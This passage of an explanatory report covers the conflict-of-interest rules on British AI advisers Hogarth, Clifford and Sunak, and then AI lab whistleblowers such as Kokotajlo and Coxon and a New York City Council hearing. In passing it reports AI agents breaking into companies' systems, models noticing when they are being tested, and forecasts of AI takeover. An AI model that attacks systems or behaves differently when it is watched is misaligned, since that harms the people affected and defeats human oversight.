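The institute is probably the best British protection against what von Knebel calls information capture, because officials with their own test results do not have to take a company's word for how dangerous a model is. But Hogarth built only the part of his programme that the labs were willing to support, which is much less than he had asked for in his essay. The labs give the institute access by agreement, and it can't compel them to answer questions under oath. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised stronger safeguards, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

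### What Hogarth sold and what he kept

Hogarth's investments conflicted with his new job because he would be examining companies in which he owned shares. The government decided that four of them fell within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, the safety start-up Conjecture, Lakera, which protects AI systems from attack, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a London AI company that works for government departments, although it was outside the scope. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* also says that he arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI, but it does not explain how.

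Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day of the sale. This condition was clever because it kept him from profiting from any rise that his own early decisions had caused. Selling turned out to cost him a lot of money, since even a small holding in Anthropic would have grown enormously by 2026. Nobody could have known that in 2023, so the sacrifice is only moderate evidence of his sincerity. The sale did leave him with no shares in Anthropic while his institute was testing the company's models.

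Selling the safety companies mattered too, since they raised the same problem as Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan.

Hogarth stayed on as a partner at Plural, but took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope. He also agreed not to take part in procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a stake, or to pass on non-public information. He remained a director of several start-ups, including Unitary, which uses AI to moderate online content, and Oriole Networks, which develops optical networks for AI data centres. The department had limited the institute's scope to foundation models and tools for making them safe. A wider definition, such as the one it later applied to Clifford, would probably have included both companies.

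### Clifford and the move from safety to growth

Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. In July 2022 the government appointed him the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science (UK government, *Innovation heavyweights appointed to lead new Advanced Research and Invention Agency*). From August to November 2023 he was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's representative to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments committed to work together on managing AI's risks.

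In evidence to MPs about the summit, Clifford defined safety broadly, counting election interference, misinformation and biased AI as safety risks, according to the House of Commons transcript. He said many of these were old risks that AI made worse, and that they concerned him because nobody knew how much AI's capabilities would increase over the next 12 months.

Clifford was leading a review for the new Labour government within three weeks of its election in July 2024. The review produced the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which proposed more computing power, wider use of AI in public services and special zones for data centres. Prime Minister Keir Starmer then made Clifford his AI Opportunities Adviser. The plan led to the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in 2026, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

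In February 2025 the government renamed Hogarth's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its stated priorities were now cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (SC Media UK, *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*). They did not include biased AI, which Clifford had told MPs was a safety risk. The same month the government signed a non-binding agreement with Anthropic to explore how its model Claude could improve public services.

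Clifford was not solely responsible for the government's shift in priority from safety in 2023 to growth in 2025. Sunak already wanted a safety summit and Starmer already wanted economic growth when each hired him to help. Clifford's record suits both tasks, so his investments are a poor explanation for the shift. But an investor asked how Britain can benefit from AI will predictably recommend more of it, so his plan is weak evidence that growth deserved priority over safety.

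The change was not permanent either. After AI agents broke into several companies' systems in 2026, Narayan told developers not to release any AI system whose risks they could not adequately control.

### Clifford's declaration of interests

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists 39 direct investments that Clifford still held in February 2025, four more through a partnership, and stakes in six private funds. They include Helsing, a German company that makes AI for the military, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells computing time. He had also invested in Plural's fund and in Phasecraft, a quantum computing company that Hogarth chaired, and both men had owned shares in Faculty. So the two people who did most to connect the government with the AI industry were also financially connected to each other. The register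 made it possible to find this connection, but it gives no values, so it is hard to tell which interests were large enough to matter.

The government first published Clifford's interests on 10 October 2024, according to an earlier entry from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024). His work as lead reviewer of the action plan had formally ended on 3 September. Anyone who wanted to challenge his role because of his investments therefore had no official disclosure to cite until after that work had ended.

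The published conditions apply to Clifford's post as the prime minister's adviser, which began on 13 January 2025. They cover any company whose main business is AI applications, training AI models, AI safety tools, digital skills in Britain, or computing and digital infrastructure. During the appointment, Clifford could not make new investments in these companies or take part in decisions to buy or sell such investments. To change the size of a holding, he needed written permission from the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, who could also stop him from keeping any gain made since the day before he started. He also had to stay out of every public procurement decision, whether or not he had an interest in the bidder.

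Faculty was the only company whose shares he agreed to sell. He had to use "reasonable endeavours" to sell them as soon as possible, for no more than their price when he signed the agreement. If he had not sold them within six months, he and the department would decide what to do. He had sold all the shares by 24 February, six weeks after he started.

Hogarth's agreement required him to give up his stakes within a narrow scope, while Clifford's covered much more but mostly froze his stakes. A freeze prevents an adviser from buying shares the week before a favourable announcement, but shares he already owns can still rise afterwards, and he can keep the profit if he sells after leaving office. Clifford also had to withdraw from matters in which he had a financial interest. This is easy for a contract with Helsing, but he could not withdraw from AI policy in general because advising on it was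 his job.

Until ten weeks after the appointment ended, Clifford also could not take part in investment decisions or give investment advice at Entrepreneur First, or advise any of its companies within the scope. Entrepreneur First agreed not to invest in companies within the scope that he had advised or coached since his appointment. The permanent secretary could release him early after confirming that he had no commercially valuable secrets about government policy for the relevant sector.

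Ten weeks is short compared with the time policy takes. The fund that came out of the January 2025 plan did not exist until 2026, and someone who had discussed its design could have had useful information about it for most of that time. The department partly allowed for this by requiring an exit conversation with Clifford about any inside information he had and how it should affect his later investments.

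The ten-week restriction applied to investments and advice. It did not prevent him from taking a job at an AI company, and it had expired long before he took one. Clifford's appointment was due to run until January 2026, but he stepped down during 2025.

### The job at Anthropic and the chair of ARIA

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America. The Stack reported that he would join a policy team of 70 and report to Cuéllar, who had co-led California's expert group. Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

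Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA. The agency funds a lot of AI research and pays for Anthropic's technology under a commercial licence, as it does for other companies' AI. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, drawing on reporting by Sifted, reports that the government department responsible for ARIA had already reviewed and approved the arrangement. Anthropic said he had no part in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company and could not see them, because the agency's executives handled them separately with outside lawyers. It also said he would recuse himself from matters that posed a conflict of interest, and that executives decided on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

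That defence is reasonable for the licence but weaker for the chair's main duty, which is to oversee those same executives. ARIA's *Our team* calls the board the agency's "main body for oversight" and describes ARIA as having significant autonomy. A public body that answers to few outsiders depends more than most on its chair's independence.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the letter, published in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's plan "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect ARIA's independence and the commercial information ARIA held, and whether a conflict could ever be too serious for recusal to manage.

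Clifford announced on 7 September that he was resigning so that the Anthropic job would not become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. Jonathan Reynolds, the business and science secretary, had asked him to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign, which could also be true. Nobody alleged that he had done anything improper, and The Next Web found no evidence that he had.

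On 18 September the science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah's questions about ARIA. McDonald (2026) wrote that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had agreed conditions with him in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would keep the company from profiting from ARIA's information. For the last two months the department added stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic, Clifford could not use his position to support the company's fundraising or public profile, and the agency had to report to the department every fortnight on any use of these measures. The restriction on fundraising had practical relevance because Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

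McDonald defended the conditions but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. He did not answer Onwurah's hardest question, about when recusal is not enough. The ban on partnerships suggests that it is not enough when the chair's outside job limits what the agency can do, because the public then loses out even if the chair behaves perfectly. The ban protected ARIA from suspicion by stopping it from working with a leading AI company, which was tolerable for two months but would have been a real disadvantage over another full term.

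Clifford seems to have left as planned. On 1 December, ARIA's website no longer listed him. It described a board with seven non-executive directors but listed only six, and named no chair.

### The conditions on Rishi Sunak

Anthropic had already hired Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who gave Hogarth and Clifford their AI roles. In September 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then reviewed former ministers' jobs, advised on his part-time post as a senior adviser to the company. ACOBA's *Business appointment application* (2025) explains the committee's reasoning in unusual detail.

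The committee did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic only at a round table with other companies and at large events, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about it. He told the committee he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife. The committee worried more about his information and influence. He had been out of office for 14 months and the government had changed, so most of what he knew was probably out of date, but it was hard to show that all of it was. And if he contacted the government on Anthropic's behalf for any reason, the committee thought it would be "impossible" to avoid the appearance of lobbying.

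It therefore set much broader limits on Sunak's new job than the department had set on what Clifford could do after advising Starmer. The table compares the published conditions.

| | Sunak, after leaving office | Clifford, after leaving the adviser's post | Clifford, last two months at ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long | Two years from July 2024 | Ten weeks | Until 6 November 2026 |
| Contact with the British government | Could not lobby for Anthropic or start any contact on its behalf | Not restricted | Could not use his position as chair to help Anthropic |
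| Confidential information | Could not use it, with no time limit | Could not share it with people he advised | Could not use it to help Anthropic |
| Work | Strategy, economics and geopolitics only | No investment advice to Entrepreneur First, and no advice to its AI companies | No part in ARIA decisions that could favour Anthropic disproportionately |

A former prime minister has more influence than a former adviser, which justifies some of the difference in the rules. But judging by their jobs, Sunak had less opportunity to lobby than Clifford, and the stricter rules applied to him. Sunak described his job as similar to working in an internal think tank, with no contact with the British government. Clifford's job is to deal with governments, including Britain's.

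Most of Sunak's restrictions lasted two years from the day he left office, not from the day he joined Anthropic, so they ended in July 2026, about ten months after the advice. The government has since replaced ACOBA with a new system.

### What the rules can prevent

Hogarth's sale of shares at a fixed price was the most complete of these measures, because he could no longer gain from his Anthropic holding, whatever he decided. Recusal also works well when a decision concerns one company and somebody else can make it, but it works badly when the conflict covers most of a person's job. It also does not stop colleagues from knowing what the absent person would like.

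The ARIA affair is good evidence that the government should publish its assessments of conflicts of interest. Officials considered Clifford's plan in private for about a month and concluded that recusal was enough. After the announcement, the arrangement lasted five days. MPs may have judged it too harshly, but if the department had published its assessment before he started at Anthropic, they could have challenged it while he could still choose between the two jobs.

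Disclosure and recusal do little about an insider's knowledge and contacts. Tom Brake, of the campaign group Unlock Democracy, argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fair transition to AI, made a similar point about contacts in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*. He wrote that British start-ups would now compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who had every senior politician's mobile number and had gained that access by championing those start-ups. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, and Darling also feared that a chair of ARIA could learn the value of small companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

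A ban on using confidential information covers the value of a start-up, but it is hard to enforce because nobody can tell whether a piece of advice draws on that information. Much of what makes a former adviser useful isn't confidential. Clifford knows how the British government makes decisions and which arguments persuade ministers, and he would keep that knowledge under any rule.

A waiting period reduces the value of such knowledge, but friendships with officials can last for decades. Darling may still have exaggerated Clifford's access. By the time Clifford joined Anthropic, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister and the department that had employed Clifford no longer existed. Darling wants the law to require a cooling-off period for people who move from making policy to working for the companies it affects. Unlike the other measures, this would also reduce the influence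 of jobs that policymakers hope for but haven't been offered, though there is no evidence that such a hope influenced Clifford. It would deter some specialists from working in government, as such rules usually do.

Banning such ties altogether would exclude a lot of expertise. ARIA's board still includes Max Jaderberg, president of Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind advises the agency. Neither chairs it, so they have less power over it than Clifford had.

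The government also has a source of advice that it lacked in 2023, the staff of the AI Security Institute. The institute's researchers test models, so the government can check more of what founders and investors tell it. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, served as the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026, when she moved to part-time roles for personal reasons (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). The institute still recruits founders. Henry de Zoete, its director since August, started the company Look After My Bills and helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

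## Laboratory staff who resigned and warned: Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon

Sacks and Clifford advised governments while keeping their business careers. Researchers at frontier labs can seldom do the same. They must keep their employer's secrets, part of their pay depends on staying, and those who want to criticise the company publicly usually resign first. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could soon kill everyone, and his post on X had more than 100 million views within days.

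### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company, and not to tell anyone about the promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where staff cashed out their equity, and equity in a private company is hard to sell any other way.

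Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance. He resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He did not sign its non-disparagement agreement. He told The New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents with such terms and his signature. Within a week of her first report, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises, so Kokotajlo kept his equity. He could not have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the company.

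The agreements also change how to interpret the silence of other former OpenAI staff. Many of them had a large financial reason not to criticize the company. Before May 2024, the promise of secrecy kept the public from knowing this, so people might have found the silence reassuring.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. Hinton and Bengio endorsed the letter, and a California committee quoted it at the start of its analysis of SB 1047.

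The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not make staff promise to keep quiet about risks, or punish critics by withholding vested pay. They would create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They would let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about a risk after the other channels had failed.

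OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee decides when the other channels have failed, and an employee who judges badly could expose a security weakness. The signatories partly addressed this risk by saying that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

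### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the leading company slows down and makes its systems safe; in the other, it does not slow down, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030.

Kokotajlo has a better record than most AI forecasters. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year account of the period to 2026. He correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that reason step by step. He was less accurate about propaganda, which he expected to divide the internet into ideological camps faster than it has. He wrote the account before he worked at OpenAI, so his accuracy did not come from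 inside access.

*AI 2027* has held up unevenly. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and put his own estimate at around 2030. Progress has sped up since then. In the scenario, AI is doubling the pace of the leading lab's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November was not far from that, although it measured something different. Kokotajlo's main forecast will be fairly easy to check by the end of 2027. The extinction ending depends on what AI systems would try to do and whether people could stop them, and a good record on chips and training costs is not much evidence about either.

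### What protection whistleblowers have

American law provides only some of what the 13 signatories wanted. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection from punishment mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and they have to report to the authorities or to someone responsible inside the company. A researcher who trains models and posts a warning on X would probably meet neither condition.

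Congress has passed no equivalent. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) mentions an April 2026 House package that includes support for AI whistleblowers, but the package remains a proposal. Older federal laws protect people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. An employee who thinks a lab has misled its investors about safety is therefore better protected than one who thinks the lab is legally building something that could kill people.

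*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines how whistleblowers fared in other industries, using 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers typically spent one and a half to three hours on each case.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, even though rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases where the record is unclear), and 43% to 57% damaged their careers. Four received death threats. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but by their last report more than 80% had gone to someone outside it.

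As Beri and Baker point out, the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded and became famous. It therefore can't show what would persuade a silent employee to speak. Only 13% of the sample stayed anonymous, which probably understates the share among whistleblowers generally. The finding about motives has some outside support. In an earlier study of drug-industry whistleblowers who stood to receive a share of the money recovered, the top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism.

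Beri and Baker propose a government office for AI whistleblowers. It would accept anonymous reports and protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and it could pay them 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, as American financial regulators do. The proposal makes sense for rules that already exist, such as export controls on chips, but the office could only act on violations. In at least 90% of the cases, the whistleblower knew the general scope of some specific wrongdoing. The people who have left AI labs with warnings have mostly complained about legal conduct.

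### The July 2026 letter

Employees' warnings had become much more common by 2026. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, staff at the frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government for tools to slow AI development.

Reports differ on how many people signed the letter. Lichtenberg put the total at more than 1,100, and another Fortune report put it at more than 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, gives more than 1,300, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* gives roughly 1,400. Most likely, people kept signing after the letter came out and reporters used counts from different days. Lichtenberg's lower figure appeared a day after Nolan's, but Lichtenberg may have repeated an older count. The figures don't contradict each other,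 since "more than 1,100" is still true of 1,400. By mid-September the total was probably between 1,300 and 1,400.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, worked for three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. He added that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but felt they had to win the race. He urged other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like and to consider calling for different conditions.

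Colleagues still at Anthropic supported Coxon within a day or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Nolan, Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned. He wrote that researchers could not align AI systems reliably and had only methods that "nudge" them towards behaving better. A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

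These three still had jobs to lose, and their employer was about to sell shares to the public, so they were speaking against their financial interest. They may have risked less than it seems, because Anthropic's founders say alarming things themselves. Writing the same words would have taken more courage at a company that denied the danger.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, he said that no shares vested until an employee had stayed six months, and that he left two months short. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The value of his shares is unclear, but Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between its May fundraising and its November share sale, so even a small grant could have been worth a lot.

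He kept his shares in OpenAI, his old employer, but he accused both OpenAI and its main rival and wanted both to slow down. A slowdown would probably make OpenAI less valuable, so his shares gave him a reason to stay quiet. This makes his warning somewhat more credible, though a suspicious reader could still object that he was attacking OpenAI's main rival.

The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report, describes a November talk at Stanford where Coxon called his shares "blood money" but said he was keeping them. "I like money, bro," he explained. After people mocked him on social media, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. He also hoped to work for a non-profit, perhaps in AI safety research, so like Bengio he may come to depend on donors who take the danger seriously.

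### Why so many people saw the post

Coxon was repeating an old warning. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post had 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post had more than 150 million after two days, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). X can count the same person more than once, so fewer people than that saw it, but the gap between the posts is still very large. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 made headlines around the world but did not cause a comparable political reaction.

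Support from serving colleagues is one explanation for the spread of Coxon's post. It made Coxon difficult to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee and gave journalists a second story. It explains the post's later spread better than its initial spread, because the colleagues were responding to a post that had already drawn attention.

Recent events probably mattered more. When Sharma resigned, there was no widely known case of AI agents breaking into another company's systems on their own. By September, the public had heard about the attack on Hugging Face and several similar incidents. Forlini thought the attack gave people a tangible example of AI going rogue and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

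Lichtenberg stresses public anger about data centres. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about rising electricity rates, and polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their area. People who blame an industry for their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that it is reckless in other ways. However, this anger cannot fully explain the turn in opinion, which three trackers date to February and March 2026, about when Sharma posted. The anger kept growing after that.

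The posts also differed in content. Leike complained about one company's priorities, and Sharma wrote about several connected crises, of which AI was only one. Coxon said plainly that readers might die by 2030 and that the people responsible knew it.

The least flattering explanation is a cascade. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called one kind an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. In an information cascade, people sensibly set aside their own judgement and copy the crowd because so many others seem to agree. The trigger can be almost arbitrary, such as which accounts happened to share a post early.

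A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma or Leike. Similarly, the fifty followers in Goldman's argument add no evidence if they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. These explanations can all be true at once, since a frightened and resentful audience makes a cascade easier to start. With only a few resignations to compare, nobody can say how much each explanation contributed.

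### The objections

Many critics complained that Coxon had not revealed anything. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and feared it would lead to "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle on either company, because he had published no inside information about what they did. Forlini, who quotes both, wanted screenshots, emails and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and noted that Coxon had not named a project to stop or a law to pass. She still thought his message had value, partly because he had given up his shares and partly because a post without documents might make it easier for others to speak.

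Some of these critics expect a lot of a former employee. Publishing internal emails could have brought a lawsuit, and the "right to warn" signatories had failed to get protection in such cases. But Coxon may not have had much to publish. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

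Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, questioned Coxon's expertise. In a post quoted by Business Today, he said that asking Coxon about extinction was "like asking your AC guy about climate change". The comparison is partly fair. An air-conditioning engineer may know nothing about the atmosphere, and similarly, knowing how to train models did not make Coxon an authority on whether governments would react in time or how a conflict between people and machines would go.

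However, anyone who distrusts the engineer can ask a climate scientist, who has measurements and tested models. There is no comparable science of human extinction from AI. The closest field is alignment research, and several alignment researchers at Anthropic agreed with Coxon. Delangue also had interests of his own, because his company distributes AI models that anyone can download, and strict rules might restrict them. But the July attack had hit his company, which gave him a reason to take rogue agents seriously, and he later offered to help with Amodei's proposals for slowing down.

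Other critics objected that Coxon had not explained how AI would kill everyone. Marcus, who had warned the Senate about AI in 2023, considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI killed all humans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, called the reaction a "doom loop". His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

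Coxon gave his fullest explanation in November, when he told AFP that AI systems that build their successors could compress decades of research into months. If people did not understand the results, he said, there could be highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. This explains how AI might become very powerful, but not how or why it would kill people. He told the BBC that one of the hardest questions was what an AI apocalypse would look like. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes one step by step, but each added step makes such a story more likely to be wrong.

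People who share Coxon's fear answer that a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This answer is reasonable if AI becomes far more capable than people and also works against them. Critics such as Marcus doubt that it will, and the chess example gives them no reason to change their minds. The missing detail matters to legislators either way, because a rule has to prevent something specific.

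### What Coxon could observe and what he could only forecast

Much of the argument about Coxon's credibility confused his claims about the people who build AI with his predictions. He had worked beside such people for three years and had seen firsthand what they believed and how they behaved, but he had no such direct evidence of what would happen in the future.

| Claim | How Coxon could know | Other evidence |
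|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Heard colleagues say so | Hubinger, Marks and Benton agreed |
| OpenAI's staff take the stakes too lightly | His impression from working there | Its chief scientist called for "extreme caution" that month |
| Models notice when someone is testing them | Saw it in daily work | Clark reported similar signs in 2025 |
| Agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | Forecast | Amodei made a similar forecast |
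| Humanity will probably lose control of AI on the current path | Forecast | Huang dismissed his warnings as untrue |

Agreement from Coxon's colleagues is very strong evidence for his claim about what they believe, because each of them knows their own views. He wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he told the BBC that some AI workers were thinking of buying land because they feared instability.

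The same agreement is much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked at the same company, presumably read many of the same documents, and had chosen an employer known for its concern about the danger. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was about people losing control of advanced AI. Those answers are also guesses, but they come from a wider group and show that Hubinger's number was not unusual.

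Coxon's colleagues did not endorse everything he said either. He wrote about the end of the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. Marks said extinction could happen in the next few years but gave no probability. Coxon later told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", a stronger claim than his earlier ones and one that goes beyond what Hubinger said.

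### The New York City Council hearing

Hogarth had wanted governments to question lab leaders under oath, and in October 2026 New York City tried to do so. Julie Menin, the speaker of the City Council, invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business to a hearing of all 51 members, the first such hearing since 2022. None of the five came. After Menin's office warned the companies that it could issue subpoenas, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send other staff, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent someone, but SpaceX's AI unit did not, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce its subpoena.

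At the hearing on 5 October, Coxon testified in person. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, joined remotely, as did the four company representatives. Of the four, Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, while Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta worked on policy. Menin said that whistleblowers deserved to be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). She had personally invited Coxon and was promoting her own bills, so the former employees had a sympathetic host.

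Coxon said it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI" on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. Dugan, who covered the hearing for The Wall Street Journal, reports that Menin asked the company representatives how likely the worst case was. Dwyer said she did not know, but that it did not matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable".

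This was a humane answer, but if a 1% chance is unacceptable and OpenAI does not know what the chance is, the company needs to explain why it keeps building more powerful models. The day before, Altman had told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits, and Menin pressed the representatives on this. Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the technology.

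The council also asked about the treatment of staff. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said that she had not been involved in the decision and did not know whether that was the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. She may have been truthful, but a company that chooses its witness can limit what the council learns, because even a witness under oath can't provide information she doesn't have.

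The former employees could speak more freely than the company representatives, but they had less recent information and no authority to promise anything. They had interests as well. Kokotajlo's organisation, for instance, attracts more attention when people take his forecasts seriously. The representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta said they supported some safeguards, including outside evaluators, but the council learned little new from this because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised evaluators access in September.

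### What happened to the bills

Menin had announced her bills ten days before the hearing. She argues that cities should act when the federal government fails to, and points out that New York regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons (Gioino, 2026, *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*). One bill would ban the sale or use of certain AI models in the city unless an outside body had validated them and a person could shut them down. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation. Other bills would let people sue companies that failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable misuse, and protect employees and some contractors who report a serious threat to public safety.

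The whistleblower protection would fill part of the gap in SB 53, since it does not seem to be limited to people in safety jobs. Menin also wants to give people whose complaints lead to penalties 25% of the money the city recovers, which is within the range Beri and Baker suggest. But a quarter of a $25,000 penalty is $6,250, far less than the value of the shares a lab researcher might give up, so the reward would matter only in cases with many violations.

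Coxon told the council that shutdown switches, the best-known proposal, might help in the short term but would probably not be enough to ensure safety, and that the development of frontier models had to slow down. A city can set conditions for products sold within its borders, but it has little power over a training run in another state. By early December the council did not appear to have voted on the bills.

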